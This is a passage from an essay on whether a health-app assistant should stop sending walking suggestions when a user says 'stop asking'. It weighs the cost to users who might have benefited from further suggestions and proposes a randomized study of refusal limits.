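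One objection to a stop rule is that it fails people who would have benefited from more suggestions. Someone may say "stop asking" after a bad day at work and be glad a month later that the app continued. Suppose 100 people say it, and ten of them would have become regular walkers with further suggestions. Under the rule, those ten might lose years of better health so that the other 90 avoid some messages they could have ignored. A doctor whose patient refuses to discuss smoking will usually raise it again at a later appointment, and few people think that is wrong.

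The objection is right that some people will lose out. But the assistant can't tell which ten they are, and carrying on means overriding all 100 refusals to reach them. It also gives a learning system practice at getting past a "no", which it should not learn to do. The doctor's patience is different because the doctor sees the patient twice a year, can tell from her face how she took the question, and isn't rewarded for every cigarette she gives up.

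After the suggestions stop, she can still ask the assistant about walking, look at her steps or turn the suggestions back on. When she signs up, the app could ask whether she would like a single check-in three months after any future refusal. If she agrees, she will have chosen that message in advance, and she can cancel it.

Health researchers have accepted a similar loss. The LowSalt4Life 2 algorithm is rewarded when people open the app. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* explains that people who have learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening it, so the algorithm may send them fewer reminders than would be ideal. The researchers thought this was acceptable because fewer reminders reduce burden and habituation.

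The objection is much stronger when silence is dangerous. If someone with diabetes tells an assistant to stop asking about insulin, the assistant should tell her once, accurately, what could happen without it, and offer to put her in touch with her clinic. A nurse can find out whether she is confused, depressed, short of money or making an informed choice, and none of these is a reason for the app to send a sharper message.

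Researchers could measure what users lose when an assistant stops making suggestions early, without ignoring anyone's refusal. They could randomly assign new users to a limit of one, two or three declined suggestions, tell them about the limits, and let "stop asking" end the suggestions at once in every group. After six months they could compare how much people in each group walk, how many turned the suggestions back on, and how they all feel about the assistant, including those who no longer use it.
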